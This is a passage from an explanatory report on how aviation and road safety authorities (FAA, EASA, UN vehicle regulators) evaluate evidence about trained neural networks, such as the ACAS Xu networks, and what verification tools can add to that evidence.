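# How verification tools can inform regulators' assessment of machine learning in autonomous systems

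## What an authority must decide, and how machine learning changes the evidence

Aircraft, cars and other autonomous systems increasingly contain functions that engineers train on data instead of writing by hand. In this practice, called machine learning, a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match a large set of examples. A trained model can pick out a runway in a camera image or a pedestrian at the roadside, tasks for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules. The public bodies that oversee safety, here called authorities, must judge whether the risk of using such a system is acceptable, mostly from evidence that the manufacturer supplies. Verification tools produce or check part of that evidence by proving mathematical properties of a trained model, searching for failures in simulation, or scoring how well a model performs on altered inputs.

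### Approval and self-certification

Authorities make this judgment at different times. Under approval before use, a company (the applicant) submits its evidence, and the authority issues a certificate before the product enters service. Civil aircraft follow this route, as do new types of car in Europe. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the published standards and sells it without asking permission. The authority acts afterwards, by testing samples, investigating defects and ordering recalls. The United States regulates cars this way, through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

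An aviation authority must decide before a system carries passengers, so it needs evidence that predicts how the system will behave. A road authority under self-certification can also learn from crashes, although by then people may have been hurt. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes the car industry's approach as relying on millions of driving hours, with a human driver expected to step in when something goes wrong.

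Approval rules usually give applicants some freedom in how they show compliance. A method the authority has accepted for this purpose is called a means of compliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes such methods in advisory circulars and considers others that applicants propose. An applicant can therefore use a new verification tool without a change in the law, if the authority agrees to accept its results as evidence.

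### How much risk is acceptable

For large passenger aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets the permitted probability of a failure condition according to the severity of the harm it would do. A failure condition is a bad state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of faults produced it. Each severity class also corresponds to an assurance level, which determines how much evidence the function's developers must provide.

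| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; crew may be unable to cope | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
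| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less; no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The figure for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour, comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British officials preparing to certify Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or one per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them.

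The target thus applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole, and the FAA states that it is not an accident-rate goal. If experience shows that the failure can happen, a low calculated probability does not make the design acceptable. In addition, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable it is. Designers traditionally satisfy this last rule by duplicating equipment, but three copies of one trained machine learning model will make the same mistake when they receive the same input. The FAA counts failures as separate only if the applicant can show that they are independent.

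The probability arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break, but software doesn't wear out or break. Its mistakes are present from the start and stay hidden until some input triggers them. The FAA therefore distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in the requirements or the design. Engineers once dealt with errors by testing a system exhaustively. Complex systems have too many possible states for this, so the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, documented work to find and remove errors, with more rigor where the consequences are worse. The required assurance level depends on the use rather than the technology. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies which lamps are plugged into an aircraft's electronics, which needs level A for the emergency lighting but level D for the cabin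 lighting.

### How conventional software earns trust

DO-178C is the usual means of compliance for airborne software. Committees of industry and government experts in the United States and Europe wrote the standard jointly. It is part of a larger process in which engineers first assess the hazards of the whole aircraft, then allocate requirements to each system, and finally divide these between hardware and software.

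The software team starts from written requirements, for example that a warning shall sound when the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The team refines each requirement until a programmer can implement it, and records which code implements which requirement. Following these links in both directions, called tracing, reveals requirements that no code implements, as well as code that no requirement calls for and that might do something nobody intended.

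Testers then derive their tests from the requirements. In the example they would try 499 feet and 501 feet, with the gear up and with it down. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise, a measurement called structural coverage. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. Measuring coverage reveals code that the requirements-based tests never reached, which points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. High coverage does not prove that the code is correct.

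### The ACAS X family

ACAS X, a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems, is useful for comparing this kind of evidence with what a trained model allows. Such a system tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, when one comes too close, gives the pilot instructions for avoiding it. The older system, TCAS II, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. ACAS X doesn't learn from data either, but its engineers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities and every outcome has a numerical penalty. A computer calculates in advance the expected penalty for each possible instruction in each situation and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

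ACAS Xa is the variant for large aircraft with pilots, and Xo adds functions for special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can command turns as well as climbs and descents. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), an FAA presentation, also lists versions in development for small drones and rotorcraft. Maggard classes a missing or incorrect instruction from ACAS Xa as hazardous, which puts the software at level B. The FAA tolerates a higher probability of this failure than usual because pilots look out of the window and controllers keep traffic apart, but it does not lower the software level.

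ACAS Xa is in service. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) includes it among the systems permitted in US airspace, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows large aeroplanes to carry it in place of the older logic. The regulation's carriage requirement does not apply to unmanned aircraft, so it has no bearing on ACAS Xu.

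The neural-network versions are research systems, built to solve a storage problem. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the horizontal table for ACAS Xu took more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers had thinned it by a factor of 180. Older certified avionics would need it to be under about 120 megabytes. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table, which reduced the storage to 2.4 megabytes. The version that other researchers have studied most has 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous instruction and range of time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Published proofs about "ACAS Xu" usually concern these networks, not the tables.

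### What a neural network is

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds the products together with a constant: z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. It then applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Weighted sums alone would reduce to a single weighted sum, but the ReLU lets the network represent complicated functions by joining many flat pieces. Training begins with random weights. A program runs examples through the network, measures the error with a formula called a loss function, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjusts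 all the weights to reduce it. After many repetitions, the engineers freeze the weights, so the model in the aircraft or car no longer learns.

Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks takes five numbers describing the encounter, passes them through six layers of 50 neurons and returns five scores, one for each instruction: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The networks are tiny by current standards, with about 13,300 weights and constants each and about 600,000 in all.

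### Where the conventional evidence weakens

Engineers cannot write a requirement that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the training examples become part of the specification. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of US and European policy by industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, observes that the intended behavior emerges from training instead of from written statements. A gap in the data then acts as a gap in the requirements, but a reviewer cannot find it by reading a document. The ACAS Xu networks are an unusually favorable case because the original table gives the right answer at every point on its grid.

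Applicants can make up for some of this loss by writing down the conditions in which the model is to work, known as the operational design domain. For a landing camera, these might include the types of runway, the distance, the weather and the position of the sun. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the FAA regards a model's output inside the domain as intended behavior and its output outside the domain as unintended, and expects the data to cover the domain. For ACAS Xu, checking whether an input belongs to the domain means comparing five numbers with their limits. The check is much harder for a camera, because a condition such as "light fog" can't be measured directly from an image.

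Machine learning disrupts tracing more, because every weight in a network contributes to many outputs and training sets all the weights together. An engineer can point to the line of code that compares altitude with 500 feet, but cannot say which requirement the 7,000th weight of a network serves. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that a fixed model may give different outputs for identical inputs. The second objection applies to models whose output is partly random, such as many text generators. A frozen network like those in ACAS Xu performs the same arithmetic every time, so its outputs are repeatable, but its weights still cannot be traced to individual requirements.

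Structural coverage loses nearly all its meaning for a neural network. The code that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and every input passes through all of it, so Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can give 100% coverage. The ReLU treats positive and negative values differently, but one line of code handles every neuron, and an ordinary input covers both cases by leaving some neurons positive and some negative. The pattern of neurons that are on and off distinguishes one region of a network's behavior from another. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, and one test covers one of them. Code coverage doesn't check the entries of a lookup table either, but a computer can check that finite list one by one, whereas a network also gives outputs for all the inputs that would fall between a table's entries.

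In practice developers fall back on testing the network with held-out data, which are examples not used in training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) holds that this is not sufficient for an assurance case. One reason is that held-out examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples and have the same gaps. Another is that an average can hide the cases that matter. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, state by state. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99% of the states where it returned "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of those where it called for a turn. If nine states in ten needed no action, a network that scored 97% on those and 60% on the rest would still have an overall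 accuracy of 93%.

These figures need careful interpretation. Julian and colleagues reported 90 to 94% agreement on turns for a network trained with a loss function that penalizes a wrong choice of instruction more heavily. They used a table with 120 million grid points in all, while Boniol and colleagues used five tables with nearly 90 million each, which may explain part of the difference. Boniol and colleagues also count a weak left turn in place of a strong one as a disagreement, although it may be harmless. They propose avoiding the approximation by storing the table's decisions in a compressed diagram that reproduces every one exactly. For ACAS Xu, an authority might reasonably ask an applicant why a trained model is necessary when an exact alternative exists. That alternative is not available for pedestrian recognition, because there is no table to compress.

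In 2021 SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aerospace industry, reached a similar conclusion in a joint statement of concerns. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) presents the document as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards cannot be relied on for this technology. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the concerns include specifications that consist of data, the sufficiency of the training data, unintended behavior that ordinary testing is poor at detecting, and models that neither designers nor users can interpret. The statement also raises the problem of connecting a component known by its error statistics to systems designed to be deterministic. This problem reflects the distinction between failures and errors. A vision model that misses one runway marking in a thousand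 has not broken, and there may be no identifiable mistake in its design to correct. The calculations used for broken parts and the procedures for removing design mistakes were not devised for a component that has an error rate even when it works as intended.

Conventional methods still work for some parts of a machine-learning system. The loop that runs the network is ordinary software, and developers can trace and test it as such. They must also show that the network on board behaves like the one they trained, since the two often run on different hardware. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites work showing that some machine-learning functions, including one that reads runway signs, can fit conventional assurance up to level C. Both the demands and the harm from a mistake rise steeply above that level.

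### Four questions

Much confusion about verification tools comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another. The table below lists four questions that an authority might ask about an ACAS Xu network.

| Question | Example | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network satisfy a stated property? | With an intruder close and straight ahead, does it ever return "clear of conflict"? | A proof, or an input that breaks the property |
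| Where does the system fail? | Which encounters end in a near collision? | A set of failing cases |
| How much does performance drop when inputs change? | How many instructions change if the measured bearing is two degrees off? | A score |
| How often will the system fail in use? | How many near collisions occur per flight hour in real traffic? | A probability, with its uncertainty |

A proof about the network covers only the inputs named in the property. The aircraft can still collide if its sensors put the intruder in the wrong place. A search can find a thousand failures even when failures are rare, because it targets rare and difficult cases, and it can find none even when failures exist. A score for altered inputs depends on which alterations the tester chose. Only the last question concerns frequency, as the one-in-a-billion target does, and answering it requires knowing how often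 each situation arises in real use.

The ACAS Xu research shows how much the answers can differ. Boniol and colleagues found that the networks often disagreed with the table in precisely the states where a turn was needed. Julian and colleagues ran their networks through millions of simulated encounters with sensor noise and found that they did better than the table on most measures of safety and operation. The results are compatible because the comparison gives every state on the grid equal weight, including states that aircraft seldom enter, while the simulation weights situations by how often its encounter model produces them and measures the outcome for the two aircraft. An authority that saw only the first result would probably refuse the networks, while one that saw only the second might approve them without learning where they disagree with the table they replace.

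## How aviation authorities accept evidence about a trained model

Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States differ in how they decide what evidence to accept about a trained model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote general guidance and is now turning it into rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets companies propose their own evidence for each project. A joint committee of engineers and officials is drafting a standard that both authorities could adopt.

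### EASA's guidance

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper lists objectives, which are things the applicant should show, and for many of them it suggests how in an "anticipated means of compliance". The paper is not law, but EASA can apply its objectives to a particular aircraft through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how one project will handle an issue the rules do not cover.

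The guidance classifies AI by how people and the system share the work. A level 1 system assists a person, a level 2 system works with a person as a team, and a level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A level 1 system that only displays information can still endanger an aircraft if it shows the runway in the wrong place.

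Issue 2 covers levels 1 and 2. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine-learning components at assurance level A or B. It also rejects models that keep learning in service, and it restricts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled training examples, to level D.

EASA calls the whole procedure learning assurance. It consists of planned steps that give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in learning from data. Aerospace engineers usually draw development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA draws it as a W, made of two Vs. The first V runs from requirements through data and training to verification of the trained model. In the second, developers convert that model for the flight computer and verify it again.

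### Requirements and data

The applicant bases the model's requirements on what the rest of the system needs. For a camera model that finds the runway, the requirements might limit the error in the reported position of the runway edge and the time the model takes to respond. EASA also wants requirements for monitoring the model in service and for detecting inputs from outside its operational design domain.

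The applicant defines that domain one parameter at a time. Some parameters, such as altitude and weather, come from the aircraft's operating conditions, and others, such as contrast and blur from vibration, come from the sensor. The model's domain may be narrower than the aircraft's, for example if the aircraft can land in heavy rain but the model performs badly in it. Experts then review the parameter ranges. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) objects that developers get no further guidance on defining the domain. This is a serious gap, since later objectives on data and stability refer to it.

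Data also need requirements, covering their origin, accuracy, labels and protection against corruption. The applicant divides the data into a training set, used to adjust the weights, a validation set, used to choose between candidate models, and a test set, reserved for verification. In safety-related applications the test set must share no data point with the other two. Ideally it consists of real data, with synthetic data for situations that are hard to record, such as flight beyond the aircraft's normal limits. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a slower calculation that engineers already trust. That calculation may generate all the test data. The ACAS Xu networks, which imitate a table, seem to be surrogate models.

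The applicant must also show that the data are complete, covering every part of the domain, and representative, with situations appearing in the right proportions. To check completeness, the applicant can divide the range of each input into intervals, which splits the input space into boxes, and count the examples in each box. Five inputs with ten intervals each give 100,000 boxes, which a computer can check in moments. Images have far too many pixels for this method. The applicant can instead count examples by altitude, time of day and similar conditions, but two photographs taken under the same listed conditions may still differ in ways that matter. EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background. Drawing on MLEAP, a research project it managed, EASA expects most completeness assessments to need several methods and a great deal of expert judgment.

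### Training and generalisation bounds

Before training, the applicant records the network's architecture, the loss function, the method of choosing starting weights, and the acceptable levels of stability and robustness. An applicant who wants to rely on the training software as part of the evidence must qualify it as a tool. After training, EASA expects records of how the error fell, results on the validation set, and evidence that the training is reproducible.

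It also asks for a generalisation bound. This is a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. The limit is a statement of probability: with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than ε. In one classical form, which goes back to the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis, the gap is less than

√[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, and d, the VC dimension, measures the flexibility of this family of models. If d is 10,000, n is one million and δ is 1%, the formula gives 0.23. The bound therefore allows a model that is wrong on 1% of its training examples to be wrong on up to 24% of new ones. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that bounds of this type are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable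 amount of data.

The test set gives a tighter bound because the developers fix the model before trying it on those examples, so the formula no longer depends on the model's complexity. With a million independent test examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate at most about 0.15 percentage points above the measured one, again with 99% probability. This bound requires a second large data set. Both bounds assume that examples occur with the same probabilities as inputs in service. If the data contain too few night landings, the bounds will not be valid for an airline that flies mostly at night.

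### Verifying the trained model

The applicant now measures performance on the test set, passes the result to the engineers assessing the safety of the whole system, and then runs tests based on the requirements. If the results are poor, developers may correct the data or change the training, but EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set. Developers who adjust a model until it passes a test have in effect trained on that test, so they may need fresh test data.

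EASA then distinguishes stability from robustness, two terms that researchers often use interchangeably. Stability concerns ordinary fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, and the applicant must verify it throughout the operational design domain. Robustness concerns adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs, which are constructed to make the model fail. In a separate check on the learning algorithm, developers alter some training data or the random starting weights and see how much the resulting model changes.

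Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property. EASA names them as a promising means of compliance for robustness but adds that current methods appear to be limited to local evaluations. For the runway camera, a neural network verifier might prove that the answer stays within its limits for every image that differs from one photograph by no more than a slight change in each pixel. The proof does not cover photographs that differ by more than this, and the domain contains an enormous number of them.

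EASA, which examined formal methods with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace in a study called ForMuLA, also suggests using the same kind of tool to search for adversarial inputs, which developers would add to the training data before retraining the model. Retraining can improve the model, but it produces a different network, so a proof about the old network does not apply to the new one.

### Conversion and the second verification

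A trained model rarely goes into an aircraft unchanged. Developers remove the parts used only in training, convert the rest to a format the flight computer can run, and may change the arithmetic, for example to fixed-point numbers, which are rounded to a set number of digits after the point. Rounding can change a decision when two scores are nearly equal. EASA therefore asks the applicant to identify each change and set tolerances for the difference between the outputs of the original and converted models. Changes that alter the model's behavior, such as deleting weights to save memory, should be made in the training stage so that the first verification covers them.

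EASA expects existing software standards to suffice for the code itself, perhaps with additions on matters such as memory management. Graphics processors are harder because their internal operations can interfere with one another in very complex ways, and EASA says they will need their own guidance.

The applicant then repeats the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the converted model, and tests it against its requirements once it is part of the larger system. The applicant must also show that conversion has not damaged the properties established earlier. EASA goes further here than it does for robustness, and expects specific methods, such as formal ones, to be necessary. Verifiers suit this task rather well because they can check whether two versions of a network ever differ by more than a set tolerance without anyone having to define a runway in terms of pixels.

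### From guidance to rules

EASA is converting the guidance into rules through task RMT.0742. It published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. According to *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace, 2025), the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would fit this general framework into the regulations of individual aviation domains. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them or issue the second proposal.

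The guidance has also kept growing. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) criticized the W-shaped process for leaving out reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. On June 3, 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment until August 12. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built from explicit rules and logic) and level 3 applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent. An applicant preparing a project in late 2026 has one finished set of guidance, a draft successor and a proposed rule, none of them binding.

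### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

Some of the pressure for new aviation rules comes from the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in many regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life, but it sets no numerical threshold. Developers must declare the accuracy they have measured, make the system resilient to errors and faults, and guard against attacks such as corrupted training data and adversarial inputs.

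These duties apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amended the Basic Regulation, the main EU law on aviation safety, so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2, which includes Article 15, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that section. Manufacturers will therefore face the duties as aviation specifications, enforced through the usual certification process. Article 15's general wording has to be made specific to aviation because "appropriate" accuracy differs between a cabin-lighting function and a landing system.

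The Act's high-risk duties were to start applying on August 2, 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). The delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The Omnibus was published on July 24, 2026, with entry into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It also amends the Basic Regulation. Article 15 does not bind aircraft makers directly, so the date that matters to them is when the aviation rules themselves take effect.

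### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA's existing rules require an aircraft system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA expects those rules to be adequate for "learned" AI, meaning models frozen before use. It treats "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, as a subject for research that may require new regulations. A manufacturer may collect data in service and train an improved version, but each new version must go through safety assurance again.

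The roadmap recommends gaining experience where mistakes would do the least harm. A system whose failure could lead to loss of control would call for level A on an airliner, but level D may be appropriate on a small drone. The FAA admits that its existing software guidance is inadequate for learned models, mainly because engineers cannot trace the weights to requirements. It mentions two kinds of tool that could help, formal methods, for which it may set selection criteria, and extensive stress testing of the model, with further tests of the system and the aircraft. It has not said how much of either would be enough.

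When existing guidance does not answer a question about a project, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, which records the question, each side's position and the solution they agree on. The FAA has also looked at Europe's approach. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* describes a joint study of a neural network for runway guidance in light aircraft, done partly to assess the W-shaped process. More recently, the FAA sponsored a report by Paul, Prince and colleagues on Overarching Properties, a different way of organizing an argument for safety.

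### The Recommended Cruise Level case

Collins Aerospace followed this route with a real function, Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an efficient altitude that the pilot is free to ignore. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network. The function is at level D, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say that Collins deliberately chose it as a low-stakes trial.

Collins first sent the FAA a three-part white paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and how engineers collected and prepared them, and the test results showing that the model met its requirements. The two sides agreed on a means of compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets it out. The agreement covers several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. The network was only one part of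 a larger piece of software, but this did not reduce the evidence Collins had to provide.

Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, quotes the Collins engineer Kyle Ford: "It wasn't a new capability; the goal was to test the certification path itself." Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year. Both published accounts come from people close to the project, since Darren Cofer, one of Bezzecchi's co-authors, also works for Collins.

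The case shows that an applicant and the FAA can agree on evidence for a neural network, but it is a weaker precedent for more dangerous functions. At level D, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing code back to detailed requirements, the two conventional methods that fail most badly for neural networks. The engineers could presumably also use the older algorithm to get the correct answer for any input they wanted to test. A level B network that recognizes runways would have to meet both requirements, and it would have no older algorithm to supply correct answers.

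### What the FAA wants to measure

The FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model in meetings with industry. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and then show that the deployed system meets them. The right-hand column gives invented examples of how the list might apply to a cruise-altitude network.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
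|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the development data | Difference in feet between the suggested altitude and the one in the data |
| Behavior | What the model does inside its domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Suggestions at permitted weights, and at weights above the limit |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Average difference on flights that played no part in training |
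| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | A range that contains the best altitude 95% of the time |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Shift in the suggestion when the measured wind changes by five knots |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values | Examples for every combination of weight, wind and temperature band |

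A verifier could contribute most to assessing sensitivity, because it can prove a limit on how much the output changes across a whole region of inputs, while tests only sample that region. Expected error and confidence have to be estimated statistically. None of the six quantities describes how the aircraft behaves after the pilot acts on the model's output. The FAA leaves that to its ordinary process for assessing systems.

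### The joint standard

Manufacturers want to avoid proving the same thing in different ways to different regulators. AIA, the US aerospace trade association, asks regulators to recognize one another's safety findings and warns that if they each move too quickly on their own, their rules could be impossible to reconcile later. DO-178C solved this problem for conventional software because both the US and European authorities accepted it. SAE International and EUROCAE hope to do the same for machine learning with a standard numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

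The draft follows a W-shaped process similar to EASA's. Its basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For a runway camera, this would include the code that crops and rescales each image before the network receives it. Existing standards still apply to the aircraft and system above the constituent, and to the software and hardware that implement it. The draft covers the constituent itself, with objectives for requirements, data, model design, validation and verification, and it requires more evidence at higher assurance levels.

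SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the standard's first issue to frozen models trained on labelled examples, at level C or below. Developers cannot use it for functions that the hazard assessment assigns to level A or B, the two highest. The committee has not agreed on initial guidance for those levels, so the limit reflects a lack of knowledge as much as caution. The standard also excludes security and human factors.

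The FAA takes part in the committee but objects that the draft focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. The objection has some merit, because a team can follow every step and still produce a network with a dangerous flaw. But measurements of a finished model are only as reliable as the data behind them, and an authority needs process records to know whether test examples leaked into training or whether the labels were right. SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA's technical meeting in August 2025 that the draft takes a performance-based approach with set thresholds for error. The two positions may be closer in practice than in principle, because EASA's process also requires tests of the finished model and the FAA's list includes the completeness of the data.

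EASA is worried about timing because it would like to use the standard in its rulemaking. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, which has passed. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026 and a meeting scheduled for December 7. The accompanying use cases, meant to show companies how to apply the standard, are now due in June 2027.

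### Whether any function has been approved

How aviation authorities accept evidence about a trained model depends partly on what counts as machine learning. According to the FAA's roadmap, machine learning produced the risk models in ACAS X, which is already in service on large aircraft. But the ACAS X table does not come from training examples, so the system avoids most of the difficulties that EASA's process addresses.

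For trained neural networks, the clearest result is the Collins issue paper, which approves a method of showing compliance. An issue paper does not itself authorize anyone to install equipment, and neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that the FAA later approved a product containing the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed its guidance, proposed rules and research projects, but no approved machine-learning product.

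## How road authorities accept evidence about automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body where governments negotiate vehicle standards, adopted two instruments that set common rules for automated driving systems. Aviation authorities had not yet finished their rules for machine learning. An automated driving system does all the driving within its operational design domain, whereas driver assistance leaves a person responsible. Both instruments require the maker to justify its system with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft contains no quantitative performance requirements, so road authorities have no equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion target.

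### Two instruments for two legal systems

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale, including EU members, Britain and Japan. It falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognize one another's approvals. The regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules and summarizes the UN's working papers. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries outside the 1958 agreement, such as the United States and China. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of a global regulation into national law, and to notify the World Forum if it cannot.

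Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from July 30, 2026 to object, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The global regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into law. China has gone furthest in describing how it will do this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told a January meeting that the country's national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

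The two texts set nearly the same requirements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's trade association, quotes the draft as requiring a system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The system must also present no unreasonable risk, and its driving "shall not cause collisions". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the last changes before the vote were mostly editorial, but they also altered some requirements for recording data and for what the system does when it cannot continue driving.

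### An application from audit to service

Suppose an applicant wants approval under Regulation 185 for a driverless taxi that will operate in one city at up to 50 km/h. The taxi uses a neural network to find pedestrians in its camera images.

The authority audits the applicant's safety management system, the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks from development through service. Under proposed guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority, or a test organization acting for it, would check that the company's safety policy states its principles, acknowledges the risks of the work and sets out how safety decisions are made. The auditors also look for training plans and channels through which staff can report concerns. These checks cover the company rather than the taxi, and a well-run company can still produce a detector that misses people in dark clothing. The Alliance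 for Automotive Innovation objects that rules about process set no minimum for performance.

The safety case covers the taxi itself. The applicant describes the system and its operational design domain, including the streets, speeds, weather, lighting and other road users it will meet. The applicant then identifies hazards and the scenarios in which they arise, such as a child running out between parked cars, and presents evidence that the taxi handles them. The applicant must also show that these scenarios cover the domain. A guidance proposal summarized by GlobalAutoRegs suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills needed, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, but says none of these is enough alone. The draft also requires an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that it does not specify whether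 the reviewer must come from outside the company.

Most of the test evidence comes from the applicant, which tests the taxi in simulation, on a track and on public roads. The authority assesses whether those test environments, especially the simulator, are credible enough to rely on. The draft also requires documents on the qualifications of the people who run the simulation tools. For laboratories, the proposed guidance mentions ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competent testing, but does not require accreditation. If the taxi crashes during testing, the applicant must find the root cause. If the driving system contributed to the crash, the applicant must show before approval that it has dealt with the problem.

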